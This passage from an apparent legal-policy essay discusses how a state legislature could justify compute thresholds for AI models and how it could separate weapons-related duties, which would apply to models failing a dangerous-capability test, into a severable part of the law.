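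The fit is still imperfect. Better training methods raise both general ability and knowledge of biology, so a fixed threshold goes out of date whichever danger the state cites. A more capable model will also usually explain virology better unless its developer prevents it. But a state that relies on general ability doesn't have to explain why its threshold covers a model that knows nothing about pathogens.

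A legislature worried about autonomous attacks and loss of control should therefore say so in its findings, cite past incidents and explain why it expects the largest models to pose the greatest risk. The Governor of California gave such reasons in November, but courts would give them little weight unless legislators adopted them. The legislature should also explain the number it chose for the threshold, including how often the state will revise it.

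A legislature that is also worried about pathogens should say so. It could put duties about weapons in a separate part of the law, with their own findings and evidence, and apply them only to models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. The law could also state that the rest of it, including the compute threshold, stays in force if a court strikes that part down. The state would have to defend the weapons duties under strict scrutiny, but it would be defending a narrow rule.
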